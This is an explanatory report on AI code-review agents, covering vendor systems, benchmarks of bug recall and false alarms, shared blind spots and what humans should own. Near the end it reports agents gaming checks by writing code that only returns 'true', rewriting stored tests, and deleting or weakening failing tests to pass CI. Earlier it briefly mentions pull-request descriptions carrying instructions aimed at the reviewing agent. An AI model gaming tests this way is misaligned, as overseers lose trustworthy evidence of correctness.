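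Anthropic runs the system on nearly all its own pull requests. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. The system found issues in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines, averaging 7.5 issues per change, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines, averaging 0.5. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15–25 on average, so a team with 100 pull requests a month would pay roughly $1,500–2,500 to review each one once.

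The share of changes that get substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, but this doesn't show that fewer bugs reach customers. Anthropic doesn't define "substantive" or say how many bugs the system missed. Code output per engineer had also tripled in a year, so the changes themselves may have been different. The 1% figure depends on engineers marking wrong findings, and many people ignore comments they disagree with.

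A more informative measure is how often a comment leads the developer to change the code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this happened with 52.7% of the comments from OpenAI's reviewer. Cursor calls a similar measure the resolution rate. *Building a better Bugbot* (Kaplan) reports that the rate for Cursor's review agent rose from 52% to over 70% in about six months, while the bugs it flagged per run rose from 0.4 to 0.7. *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* (Zhao) puts the rate at 78%, against 31% to 63% for five competing products, but this is Cursor's own comparison, and a language model judged which comments developers had addressed.

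In a supervised pipeline, an author agent may act on every comment, including the wrong ones, and the resolution rate will approach 100% whatever the quality of the review. The resolution rate also leaves out missed bugs. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) adds a figure for "recall", but it is the bot's share of all the suggestions that authors adopted, so a defect that neither the bot nor a person pointed out doesn't count against the bot.

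### A cheaper design at Cloudflare

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare built its own system, which is faster and has more authority. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes up to seven specialist agents for areas such as security, performance and documentation, and a coordinator that combines their findings, removes duplicates and doubtful reports, and reads the source code when a finding is uncertain.

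The number of agents that review a change depends on its size and which files it touches. A change of up to ten lines normally gets the coordinator and one general reviewer, and a change of up to 100 lines gets four agents. Every specialist reviews larger changes, as well as changes of any size to security-sensitive files. The coordinator uses the most capable models, while cheaper ones handle simpler work such as checking documentation.

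| | Anthropic | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Parallel agents, each for one class of problem | Two to seven or more agents, depending on the change |
| Filter | A verification step for each suspected bug | A coordinator that judges all the findings together |
| Effect on merging | None by default | Approves, or blocks on a critical finding |
| Time | About 20 minutes on average | 3 minutes 39 seconds (median) |
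| Cost per review | $15–25 on average | $1.19 on average |

From 10 March to 9 April 2026, Cloudflare's system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 pull requests, an average of 2.7 reviews and about $3.25 per pull request. About 60% of the reviews used the full set of specialists, so the lighter reviews of small changes saved less than one might expect. A full review cost $1.68 on average.

The costs in the table aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's figure is what customers pay, and Cloudflare's is what the company spends on models, one of which it runs on its own platform and counts as free. Neither company has published results on a shared set of bugs, so nobody can tell from these figures whether the more expensive review finds more bugs. To compare them, a team could run both reviews on a few dozen old changes whose bugs it already knows.

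Kaplan's account of Bugbot suggests that such a comparison is worth repeating when the models change. An early version of Bugbot read each diff eight times, with the files in a different order each time, and dropped any bug that only one reading had found. Cursor later replaced the fixed readings with an agent that decides where to look, which brought the largest improvement. The old instructions had restrained the models to prevent false alarms, but the new agent was too cautious, so Cursor had to tell it to pursue every suspicious pattern.

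### What the reviewer should see

A review agent can start in a fresh session or continue in the one where the author agent wrote the code. The usual argument for a fresh session is that a reviewer that sees the author's reasoning will accept it too. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared the two options on 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. Review in a fresh session had an F1 score of 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the author's session. F1 combines precision (the share of reports that are real defects) with recall (the share of real defects that the reviewer finds).

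However, a single review in the author's session scored 27.1%, not significantly different from the fresh session. That result depends on leaving out one run whose records Song couldn't verify. The experiment is therefore decent evidence against asking the same session to look again, but weak evidence for using a fresh session in general.

A fresh reviewer still needs to know what the change is supposed to do. Anthropic gives the example of a panel in an insurer's customer portal that fetches data every time the page redraws. The code looks fine in the diff, but the written plan requires the panel to store the data, because the system behind it can handle only 50 requests a second. Only a reviewer with the plan can find that problem. It is probably best to give the reviewer the issue, the plan and the code, but not the author agent's conversation.

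The reviewer can also be a different model from the author. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a follow-up experiment with the same planted errors. One review by the author's model and one by a strong model from another company together caught 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the author's model caught 42.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than from mixing models. A cheap model from a third company did no better than the author's own.

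*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found an even clearer effect of ability. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 reviewed each other's solutions to 116 programming problems. When Claude reviewed GPT's drafts, it repaired 26 failing programs and broke 5 working ones, raising the pass rate from 71.6% to 89.7%. When GPT reviewed Claude's drafts, it repaired 3 and broke 13, lowering the pass rate from 91.4% to 82.8%. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to submit a final program, so it could break a working one, whereas a reviewer that only comments does less damage.

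Both models are now out of date, but the advice to choose a strong reviewer first and a different one second should still hold. Most teams seem to use whatever reviewer comes with the author agent. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 248,641 pull requests that were written by one AI product and reviewed by the same or another AI product. In 84% of them, the product that wrote the pull request also reviewed it. An author and reviewer from the same product may miss the same defects, which only a test on known defects will reveal.

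The case for giving the reviewer the whole repository is stronger. Reading only the diff is faster, but Trębacz and colleagues found that a model that could read the repository and run code caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. For example, if a change renames a field in the refund service, the diff won't show that the accounting service still reads the old name. If the accounting code is in another repository, even a reviewer with access to the whole refund repository may miss the problem.

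More access also carries more risk. A review agent that runs code from a pull request needs an isolated environment without passwords or customer data. The author's description can also be a risk, because it might contain instructions meant for the agent. Cloudflare removes the markers that would make such text look like part of the agent's own instructions.

### Comments worth reading

Cloudflare first tried giving a model the diff and a rough prompt. The model produced a flood of vague suggestions, reported syntax errors that didn't exist, and advised adding error handling to functions that already had it. Developers soon stop reading comments like these and then miss the important ones.

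Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

where P is a probability and C a cost. Suppose that a real bug costs an hour if nobody catches it in review, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. If half the comments are right, each one saves 20 minutes on average (30 − 5 − 5). If only one in ten is right, each one loses 8 minutes (6 − 5 − 9). The break-even point is about 21%. A remark about a variable name that saves two minutes is a loss even when it is correct, because it takes five minutes to consider.

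The remedy is to tell the agent what to leave out. Cloudflare tells its security reviewer to ignore theoretical risks that need unlikely conditions and problems in code that the change doesn't affect. Cloudflare considers such exclusions the most valuable part of its prompts, and its system averages 1.2 findings per review. Anthropic suggests limiting each review to five nits, giving a count of the rest in the summary, and not commenting on generated files or anything that CI already enforces.

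How much authority the agent should have depends partly on the harm its mistakes could cause. A wrong comment wastes a few minutes, a wrong block can delay an urgent repair, and a wrong approval can put a defect into production. It makes sense to start with comments and allow blocking only for severe findings, once the team has measured how often those are right. People also need a way to override a block. At Cloudflare, a human reviewer can write "break glass" to force approval, and reviewers did so on 0.6% of pull requests.

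The review agent at Cortex, a developer-tools company, can request changes but never approve, Buenahora reports, and it ends each review with an estimate of how much human effort the change deserves. Teams decide in their merge rules whether an agent's approval should ever replace a person's.

### When to review again

A review covers only the version that the agent read. If the author agent pushes a repair later, the repair may contain a new bug. Anthropic's product can run once when the pull request opens, after every push, or only when someone asks. Reviewing after every push covers each new version but costs more. At $20 a review, a pull request with five more pushes after it opens costs $120 to review.

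Teams can do much of the repeated reviewing earlier and more cheaply. At Cortex, the reviewers' instructions are files in the repository, so a developer's coding agent can run the same reviews locally and fix the problems they find before CI runs the final review. Teams should still review the exact version they intend to merge.

Reviews can also repeat forever. The review agent finds six nits, the author agent rewrites the code to fix them, and the review agent finds five more in the new code. Anthropic's documentation suggests a rule that, after the first review, the agent reports only Important findings and no new nits. At Cloudflare, the coordinator receives its previous comments and the developers' replies. It closes the findings that the author has fixed and accepts "won't fix" as a reply.

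Telling an agent which tests failed shortens the repair cycle more than repeatedly rejecting its work. Cuadron and Gupta repeatedly told two of their models that the work had failed, without saying why. The share of mistakes repaired rose from 30% after one round to between 54% and 59% after eight, and no round after the fourth added more than three points. Naming the failing tests once worked about as well as three rounds of rejection without a reason. A team should therefore send the author agent the failing test and its output, and call in a person after three or four failed attempts.

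Every repair also needs a run of the full test suite, not just the test that failed. In the main benchmark, allowing one repair after each failure raised the share of completed sequences by 1 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model, but it also raised the share in which the agent broke a previously passing test by 3 to 9 points.

### Moving control upstream of review

If reviewers keep making the same comment, the team can write it down as a rule for the review agent. Anthropic's reviewer reads general project instructions from CLAUDE.md and review instructions from REVIEW.md. OpenAI's reads AGENTS.md, and GitHub (2026) added support for that file to Copilot's reviews in June. For the refund service, a rule could require code to use the shared money library to round each amount to the number of decimal places its currency uses.

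*Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) reports that OpenAI's review agent found 98% of the required violations in a test when it had the project's rules, and 58.3% when it didn't. OpenAI designed the test around those rules, so it measures how well the agent follows instructions, not how many unknown bugs it finds. Broad rules created noise, so Srikanth recommends narrow ones that name a safe alternative. Srikanth also recommends testing each rule on a change that breaks it, a similar change that doesn't, and an unrelated change.

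Written rules go out of date, but an author agent will keep following them. Cloudflare has a reviewer that looks for major changes, such as a switch to a different test tool, made without updating AGENTS.md.

In *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (Stolze and Strässle, 2026), five practitioners describe how their organisations moved more control to the stages before review. They are a software architect, an engineering manager at an energy utility, a team lead in construction software, and two senior front-end engineers, one at a digital agency and one at an industrial technology firm. The paper also draws on a survey of 50 graduates of Stolze and Strässle's institution. The study is small and mostly covers Swiss and Central European practice, and the agency engineer is also a co-author.

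Stolze and Strässle call the result "layered supervision". Specifications and instruction files guide the agent before it writes anything, automated checks enforce whatever a machine can test, and people judge the rest. The architect estimated that two thirds of the time on a task now went into refining the specification. The same team had three planning agents propose approaches and a fourth rank them. Developers watched the work in progress so they could interrupt early.

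Several of the organisations had also turned review comments into checks that fail the build, for example when code is duplicated or one part of the system uses another that it shouldn't. "If a rule is relevant, it must be enforced through linting," said the engineer from the agency. A linter checks the code whether or not the agent followed its instruction file, so a rule is worth putting in both the file and the linter where possible. The review agent can then check the rules that no linter can express.

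These practices were still uncommon among the survey's respondents in late 2025, when 13 of the 50 used instruction files and 6 used a structured sequence from requirements to design to tasks. The engineering manager said that, without enough control, AI-generated changes had built up for several months faster than people could review them, and the team eventually had to rewrite a substantial feature from scratch.

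The architect doubted that the same methods would work on an old system, because they depended on a modern, consistent codebase. In older code, existing examples often contradict each other, and an agent may copy the wrong one. A team with an old billing service, for example, may need to write tests for the behaviour its customers rely on before it writes any rules for agents.

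## What review agents and human reviewers catch and miss

### What arrives at review

A change has usually passed its tests by the time it reaches a reviewer, but passing is weak evidence that the team should merge it. METR asked four maintainers of three open-source Python projects to judge 296 AI-written fixes as they would in their own work. The fixes were for issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues that uses tests to decide whether a fix works, and 265 of the 296 had passed. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each fix.

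Maintainers' decisions vary, so METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted 68% of those. METR divided the AI scores by this baseline, so a raw acceptance rate of 34% counted as 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the issue, some broke other code, and others were badly written.

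Half is probably too pessimistic for a pipeline in late 2026, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest models among them were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tests newer models on larger tasks. Cognition had more than 20 open-source developers write criteria for whether they would merge a solution into a project they maintain, and each spent over 40 hours per task. A solution scores zero if it fails any "blocking" criterion, and otherwise gets a weighted share of the points.

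In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The best score in Cognition's own October results was 45.5%, for Claude Opus 5.5. The share of Fable 5.2's changes that were fit to merge may be higher than its score, because a solution can meet every blocking criterion and still lose points. If such solutions earned 80% of the points on average, then about 61% of solutions met every blocking criterion (0.491 / 0.8). The share can't be lower than 49.1%, so Fable 5.2 failed a blocking criterion on at most about half of the tasks. The tasks are deliberately hard, so it should do better on a team's small billing bugs.

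Many of the criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness, meaning requirements that the instructions don't state but a careful developer would infer. For example, a bug reported in one place may also exist in neighbouring code. An author agent could fix the rounding of refunds, pass every refund test and leave the same error in discounts, so whoever reviews the change has to think to check discounts too.

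### How many known bugs review agents find

Measuring recall requires a list of real defects, and many benchmarks take theirs from human review comments. Such lists include trivial remarks and omit bugs that every reviewer missed. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, instead built their benchmark from 1,000 bugs that people had confirmed and fixed in 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers caught half of these before the merge. The other half reached the main code, and Yang and colleagues traced each one to the pull request that introduced it, using the lines that the later fix changed.

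The review agent gets the pull request's title, description and diff, and the project as it stood at the time, with no hint that there is a bug. It ranks its findings by severity. Three language models then vote on whether any of the top five describes the known bug. On 40 samples, the voting results agreed almost perfectly with human judgements.

| Model | Bugs that human reviewers caught | Bugs that human reviewers missed | Average | Cost per review |
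|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 64% | 72% | $2.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70% | 47% | 58% | $1.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66% | 49% | 57% | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64% | 48% | 56% | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59% | 36% | 48% | $1.22 |
| GPT-5 mini | 55% | 33% | 44% | $0.13 |

Between February and July 2026, recall rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Opus 5. Stronger models have come out since, so the current figure is probably higher. But every model in the table did worse on the bugs that human reviewers had missed, which are the ones a team would most want a second reviewer to catch.

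The best agents in *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) did much worse, finding only about 33% of 174 known defects in 11 Python projects. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%. The choice of model and the kind of bug seem to explain most of the gap between 33% and 72%, because the models in *CR-Bench-v2* were older and all 174 defects had escaped human review. GPT-5 mini, which was tested on both benchmarks, found 33.7% of these defects and 33.4% of the missed bugs in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, although the set-ups differ, so such a close match is partly luck.

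Two other benchmarks use issues that came up during review. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (March 2026) turns human comments into tests that the code fails. A review counts as correct if a separate coding agent, reading only the review, can make the test pass. Review tools caught about 40% of the issues. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) follows a change through several rounds of comments and revisions, like those between an author agent and a review agent. The review systems it tested had consistently low recall because the evidence for a defect was spread over earlier discussion and code that had since changed.

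| Test | Known defects | Who decides that a finding is correct | Model and date | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 1,000 bugs | Majority vote of three models | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 71.9% | Not measured |
| Pereira and colleagues | 174 bugs | Three models, averaged | GPT-5.2, late 2025 | 33.0% | 17 points more useful comments than GPT-5 mini |
| Pereira and colleagues | The same 174 | The same | Gemini Code Assist, model undisclosed | 8.1% | 78.0% of comments useful |
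| *Code Review Agent Benchmark* | Issues that human reviewers raised | A test that a coding agent must make pass | Review tools of early 2026 | About 40% | Not measured |

Even the 72% is probably too high for a company with a large private codebase. Yang and colleagues ran four of the strongest models on 800 more tasks from two private repositories at one large company, each with over 100,000 source files on average, and performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, but that difference explains just a fifth of the drop. Some of the rest may be due to business knowledge that no model has, and some to models having seen the later fixes to popular public projects in training.

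### False alarms

A review model can catch more bugs by rejecting more code, including code that is correct. In *RTLReview-Bench*, a test cited in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), twelve current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and buggy modules in Verilog, a language for designing chips. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, but they also rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) likewise found that models often judge correct code as failing its requirements. One known cause is that they demand error handling the code doesn't need.

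Even a modest false alarm rate produces many false alarms when most changes are sound. Take 1,000 changes of which 50 are defective, and a review agent that flags 60% of the defective changes and 5% of the sound ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Sound | 48 | 902 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

Only 30 of the 78 flagged changes are defective, a precision of about 39%. A team that lets this agent block merges will hold up more good changes than bad ones. Precision also depends on how common defects are in the code the agent reviews. If 10 of the 1,000 changes are defective instead of 50, the agent flags 6 of them and about 50 sound ones, and precision falls to 11%. Developers whose changes are mostly safe will come to think the agent is useless, even though it catches the same share of defects.

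The unflagged changes matter more to anyone who wants to merge without human review. Of those 922 changes, 20 (2.2%) are defective, compared with 5% of all changes before the review. An agent with 60% recall therefore cuts the risk that a change it passes is defective by a little more than half.

Precision is hard to measure on real pull requests, because a finding that doesn't match the known bug may be a different real bug. Pereira and colleagues instead count the share of comments that either identify the known bug or make another valid suggestion. Gemini Code Assist did well by that measure, with 78.0% of its comments useful, but it missed more than 90% of the known bugs. A team that only asks its developers whether comments are helpful, or counts the comments they mark as wrong, as Anthropic does, could rate such a reviewer highly because neither method measures missed bugs.

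The judging is also approximate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models that graded the comments, agreed with the majority of three expert developers on 71.7% of a sample of 60, and the experts often disagreed with each other. The three models ranked the agents similarly but gave quite different scores, so comparisons between agents are more reliable than the absolute scores.

Field data on what developers do with the comments has a similar weakness, because "resolved" describes the state of a discussion thread, which a developer can close without repairing anything. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) reports that developers at the appliance maker Beko resolved 73.8% of automated comments in a deployment that covered 4,335 pull requests. Yang and colleagues note that developers also complained of faulty and irrelevant comments and that pull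 requests took longer to close on average. Someone has to compare the code before and after a comment to find out whether it led to a repair.

### What human reviewers find

Human recall is harder to measure because reviewers seldom work on changes with a known list of bugs. In the dataset used by Yang and colleagues, human reviewers caught 50% of the bugs, but only because the researchers selected equal numbers of caught and missed bugs.

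The older record is not flattering. At Microsoft, Bacchelli and Bird found that style corrections, small improvements and questions about intent made up most review comments. Czerwonka and colleagues, also at Microsoft, concluded in 2015 that code reviews "do not find bugs", meaning deep errors of logic. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study of Mozilla in which 54% of reviews failed to identify bugs in the commits they approved. (That is a share of reviews and not of bugs, so it doesn't mean that reviewers caught the other 46% of bugs.)

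In research that *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites, about 75% of the defects that reviewers found concerned maintainability, which is how easily people can understand and change the code. Reviewers also pay less attention to the later files in a long change, so they may miss a bug because its file appears late in the list.

A second careful look can find mistakes in code that people have already reviewed and merged. When Cognition audited the merged pull requests behind its benchmark, it frequently found overlooked edge cases, and its reference solution differed from the merged one in 80% of tasks. In one project, an auditing agent found a security vulnerability in code the maintainers had accepted.

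*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) uses the Microsoft findings to argue that agents should replace mandatory human review for most changes, and that people should review only high-risk changes, new architecture and code where the law requires a named person. Monperrus argues that human approval of agent-written code gives only an appearance of safety, because nobody can spot subtle errors by reading hundreds of plausible lines. The claim that human review is weak is well supported, though mostly by studies of human-written code.

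Review agents miss some bugs that people find. Claude Opus 5 missed about a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging, so a team that had dropped those reviewers would have merged those bugs. Yang and colleagues conclude that, with current agents, merging without human review is justified only for narrow, low-stakes changes.

### Which defects each is better at

Yang and colleagues also estimated how the chance of catching a bug varies with each property of the bug and the code change, holding the others equal. They report odds ratios, which multiply the odds of catching a bug. For example, a 70% chance is odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33. An odds ratio of 2 doubles those odds to 4.67, an 82% chance.

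| Property | Odds ratio | A 70% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| The bug is visible in the diff | 2.62 | 86% |
| The bug is severe | 1.91 | 82% |
| The diff is larger by one standard deviation | 0.59 | 58% |
| The pull request fixes a bug, compared with adding a feature | 0.52 | 55% |
| The bug harms usability, compared with function | 0.45 | 51% |

The result for bug fixes is the least obvious. Yang and colleagues suggest the agent focuses on whether the fix works and neglects what else it might break. The refund change is a bug fix, and a reviewer could easily confirm that three refunds now add up to $10.00 without considering refunds in yen.

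Relative to agents, human reviewers did better on maintainability (odds ratio 2.7) and worse on severe bugs (0.45) and reliability bugs, such as crashes (0.59). Because the benchmark fixes the human success rate at 50%, these ratios compare each group's relative strengths across bug types and don't establish which group catches more bugs of a given type. They fit the older finding that people mostly comment on maintainability, and they suggest where to direct limited human attention.

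Review agents rarely miss a bug because they didn't open the right file. Across the six strongest models in the study, 95.6% of runs opened the file with the bug, 80.2% reported something about that file, and 56.2% correctly diagnosed the bug. Only about 8% of the agents' steps ran code, but doing so sometimes helped. Claude Opus 5 found a bug in yt-dlp, a video downloader, by fetching about 25 archived web pages and running the new code on them. The other models read the same code and missed the bug.

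Other defects can't be detected from the code alone. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of five short Python functions. When the bugs were textbook errors, such as a loop that stops one step too early, Claude found all five every time. In a second set, the code was wrong only by an industry's conventions. One function, for example, divided an insurance premium by 365 when the convention was to use the actual number of days in the year. Detection of such bugs ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model family and how obscure the convention was. Five functions are far too few to establish a general rate, but the contrast makes sense, since the code doesn't state the convention it breaks.

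| Defect | Better placed to catch it | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| A severe error of logic visible in the diff | Review agent | A strong model |
| A crash or failure under unusual conditions | Review agent | Letting it run the code |
| Code that will be hard to change | Person | A reviewer who maintains that part |
| A breach of a business rule | Whoever knows the rule | Writing the rule in the issue or as a test |
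| A confusing screen or message | Person, probably | Asking the agent to look at usability explicitly |

### Shared blind spots

Two reviewers together catch fewer defects than their separate recall figures suggest if they tend to miss the same ones. Suppose a set of changes contains 100 defects, of which a review agent catches 60 and a person working alone would catch 40. If their misses are independent, the person catches 40% of the 40 defects the agent missed, or 16, and 24 escape. If the person catches only a fifth of those 40, or 8, then 32 escape. The person may still catch 40 defects overall in the second case, but more of them are defects the agent also caught.

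In the data from Yang and colleagues, the best agent, Claude Opus 5, and the human reviewers missed the same bugs more often than chance would predict. Together they missed 17.9% of the bugs, about a quarter more than the roughly 14% expected if their misses were independent (0.281 × 0.5). Some overlap is inevitable because some bugs are hard for anyone to catch. Adding human review to the agent still cut the share of missed bugs from 28.1% to 17.9%, which is a large gain.

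An agent that reviews its own work could miss the same errors it made while writing it. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) asked models to modernise old code without changing what it did, then asked each model whether its own version preserved the behaviour. The models approved 31.7% of the 262 versions that didn't. Most of the approved errors involved how numbers behave, which is a concern for software such as billing services. Five of the ten models missed almost none of their own errors, and the other five missed between 20% and 100%. Skill at the task didn't predict how well a model caught its errors. One model changed the behaviour in 65% of cases and caught every error, while another changed it in 42% and caught none.

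That experiment had no outside reviewer for comparison, so part of the 31.7% may come from errors that any model would miss. Song cites better evidence that models share errors, from a study of more than 350 models. On one set of mostly multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options, models guessing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors, so the benefit of a second model may shrink as models improve. Song also cites evidence that models rate their own output more favourably than other output.

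A second reviewer does usually find something new, even when it is the same model again. Song measured how far two reviews by one model overlap, and only 52.2% of all their distinct findings appeared in both. That randomness is useful, and it makes the effect of using a *different* model hard to isolate. Yang and colleagues tried to do so by pooling several reviews of each change:

| Reviewers | Known bugs found | Cost per change |
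|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, once | 57% | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, three reviews combined | 61% | $6.31 |
| Three different models combined | 60% | $6.24 |
| Claude Opus 5, once | 72% | $2.97 |

Reviewing with a mix of models was no better than repeating the review with one model, and a single review by a better model beat both at half the price. But many of these bugs predate coding agents, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether a model overlooks errors in its own code. Having a different model review that code is still a sensible precaution, as long as the reviewer is about as capable as the author.

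Apart from Song's mixed result, there is little evidence that a fresh context improves review. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) compared ways of running a second review on eight cases with planted defects, each tried three times. One review found the defect in 14 of 24 attempts. Adding a second review that saw another model family's findings raised this to 18, while adding one that didn't see them raised it to 22. Kwon therefore withdrew the claim that the other family's findings had caused the improvement. Even the gain from 14 to 22 was no longer statistically significant once Kwon accounted for the repeated attempts on each case.

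Neither remedy helps when all the reviewers read the same false statement. In one task from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model endorsed a faulty condition because both the pull request's description and a code comment described it as correct. An author agent writes both texts, so it can pass a mistake on to any reviewer that trusts them, including a model from another company.

Many organisations have the author agent review its own work anyway. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders, in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code those agents wrote. The survey had 377 respondents in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished it. Its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and gains if companies worry about agents reviewing their own code.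 The question also doesn't distinguish review in a fresh session from review in the original one, or one model from another.

In the same survey, 82% said that developers also manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging. But 58% said they understand what the code is meant to do but not every detail, and only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system. Only 22% said their organisations track the defects that reach production, so most cannot tell whether review agents and human reviewers are missing the same defects.

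### Testing reviewers on a team's own bugs

Because results vary so much between codebases, Yang and colleagues recommend that teams apply the study's method to their own history. A team could take 50 bugs it fixed in the past year and find the pull request that introduced each one in the version history. It would then restore the code as it was at that pull request, delete everything later so that the agent can't look up the fix, and run the review. A person who knows the bug would decide whether any of the top five findings describes it. Running the agent on another 50 changes that never needed a fix would give a rough false alarm rate.

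Small tests like this can separate a poor reviewer from a good one, but not two good reviewers from each other. If an agent finds 30 of 50 bugs, its true recall could plausibly be from 46% to 72%. An even smaller test can easily mislead. *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (Kwon, 2026) compared a detailed review procedure with a one-sentence prompt on five artifacts, using eight problems that a quality engineer had listed beforehand. Counting partial matches, the procedure found five problems (62%) and the prompt found four (50%). Counting only full matches, the procedure found two and the prompt found none.

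Both reviews had run in the same session, and the person grading them knew which was which. Kwon repeated the test three times in separate sessions with a blind grader, and the procedure got 6 full matches out of 24, while the one-sentence prompt got 5. A larger test of 184 runs also compared two models. The stronger model's full-match rate was 16.7 percentage points higher than the weaker one's, while the procedure did slightly worse than the one-sentence prompt. In both tests on the five artifacts, the agents missed all three problems in a written document, including a passage that broke off halfway, which the quality engineer had noticed.

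Repeating the test after a model upgrade can show where the new model does worse as well as where it does better. In the study by Yang and colleagues, most upgraded models found more bugs overall, but some also missed bugs that the older model had caught, in up to 8.9% of tasks. As bugs from the author agent accumulate, they should replace the older bugs written by humans in the test set, because they are the only direct evidence of what the author and reviewer both miss.

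## Deciding what a person must own

Review agents and human reviewers both miss defects, so a team can't decide who owns an artifact by comparing how well they read code. The owner makes decisions such as who absorbs the leftover cent when a refund is rounded, and for many artifacts, reading every line isn't the best way to prepare for those decisions.

Four questions help a team decide what to keep with a person:

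- Can a machine check the artifact against something that the author agent neither wrote nor can change?
- How much would an error cost, and could the team undo it?
- Does a law, a standard or a project's policy demand a named person?
- Who learns from doing the work, and will the team need that knowledge later?

The first question rules out more checks than one might expect. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes how agents at the security company StrongDM passed narrow tests by writing code that only returned "true". The agents could also rewrite a test to match the code if the test was stored with it. A useful check needs a source outside the agent's reach, such as the product manager's rule, the payment provider's records or the output of the old system.

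### From requirement to release

No machine can check the refund rule itself, because all the other checks depend on it. An agent might notice that the rule doesn't cover yen, and it could list the options, but a person has to choose one for the business. After interviewing developers in 2025 about how they review code, GitHub also concluded that a model can explain a trade-off, but a person has to decide according to the organisation's goals. GitHub sells a review agent, so it had little reason to understate what agents can do.

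Acceptance criteria turn the rule into testable conditions, such as the expected refund amounts. An agent can draft them and a second agent can look for gaps, but a person should approve them before the author agent starts. Approving them takes a few minutes and probably gives more protection than spending the same time reviewing the diff.

Architecture is the division of a system into parts, with rules about which parts may use which. CI can enforce a boundary that someone has drawn, but it can't check whether the boundary is in a sensible place. A mistake may not show for a year, and by then so much code depends on it that undoing it requires a separate project. Developers may also be discussing design less than they used to. In a survey at a large software company, more developers agreed than disagreed that pull request authors now discuss design with them less before opening a pull request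 (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*).

Software Improvement Group's *Agentic AI in software engineering works best with a human* (2026) offers a little evidence on what happens when people leave the structure to agents. The firm, which sells a tool for measuring code quality, scored three systems on a scale of one to five. It wants new systems to start at four and says anything below two behaves like legacy software.

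| System | What people did | Maintainability | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastRender, a browser engine | Cursor set hundreds of agents to work for a week, largely alone | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Claude's C Compiler | A researcher set up the tests and environment for sixteen agents | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| OpenClaw, a personal assistant | People set the structure and decided what to merge | 3.1 | 4.4 |

The firm compared only three systems, and they differ in other ways that could explain the scores. The first two were demonstrations of how much agents could build alone, while OpenClaw has users and an active community of contributors. A browser engine and a compiler are probably also harder to structure than an assistant that connects existing services. The firm looked only at the structure of the code at one moment, and didn't test whether any of the systems was correct or secure. OpenClaw scored better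 but still had a flaw that let a malicious website take control of an assistant running on the visitor's own computer. The firm's main explanation, that a person defined OpenClaw's modules before and during the work, is plausible. It supports having a person own the architecture, but not having a person read every change.

Ordinary application code is the easiest to justify leaving unread, because the compiler and independent tests can check much of it and the team can usually revert it. Tests need more care, because the team relies on them to judge whether unread code is acceptable. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a security non-profit, warns that agents sometimes get CI to pass by deleting failing tests or weakening what a test requires. CI can flag a deleted test so that a person can decide whether the old expectation was wrong. A new test that only adds a case needs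 less attention than a change to an existing one.

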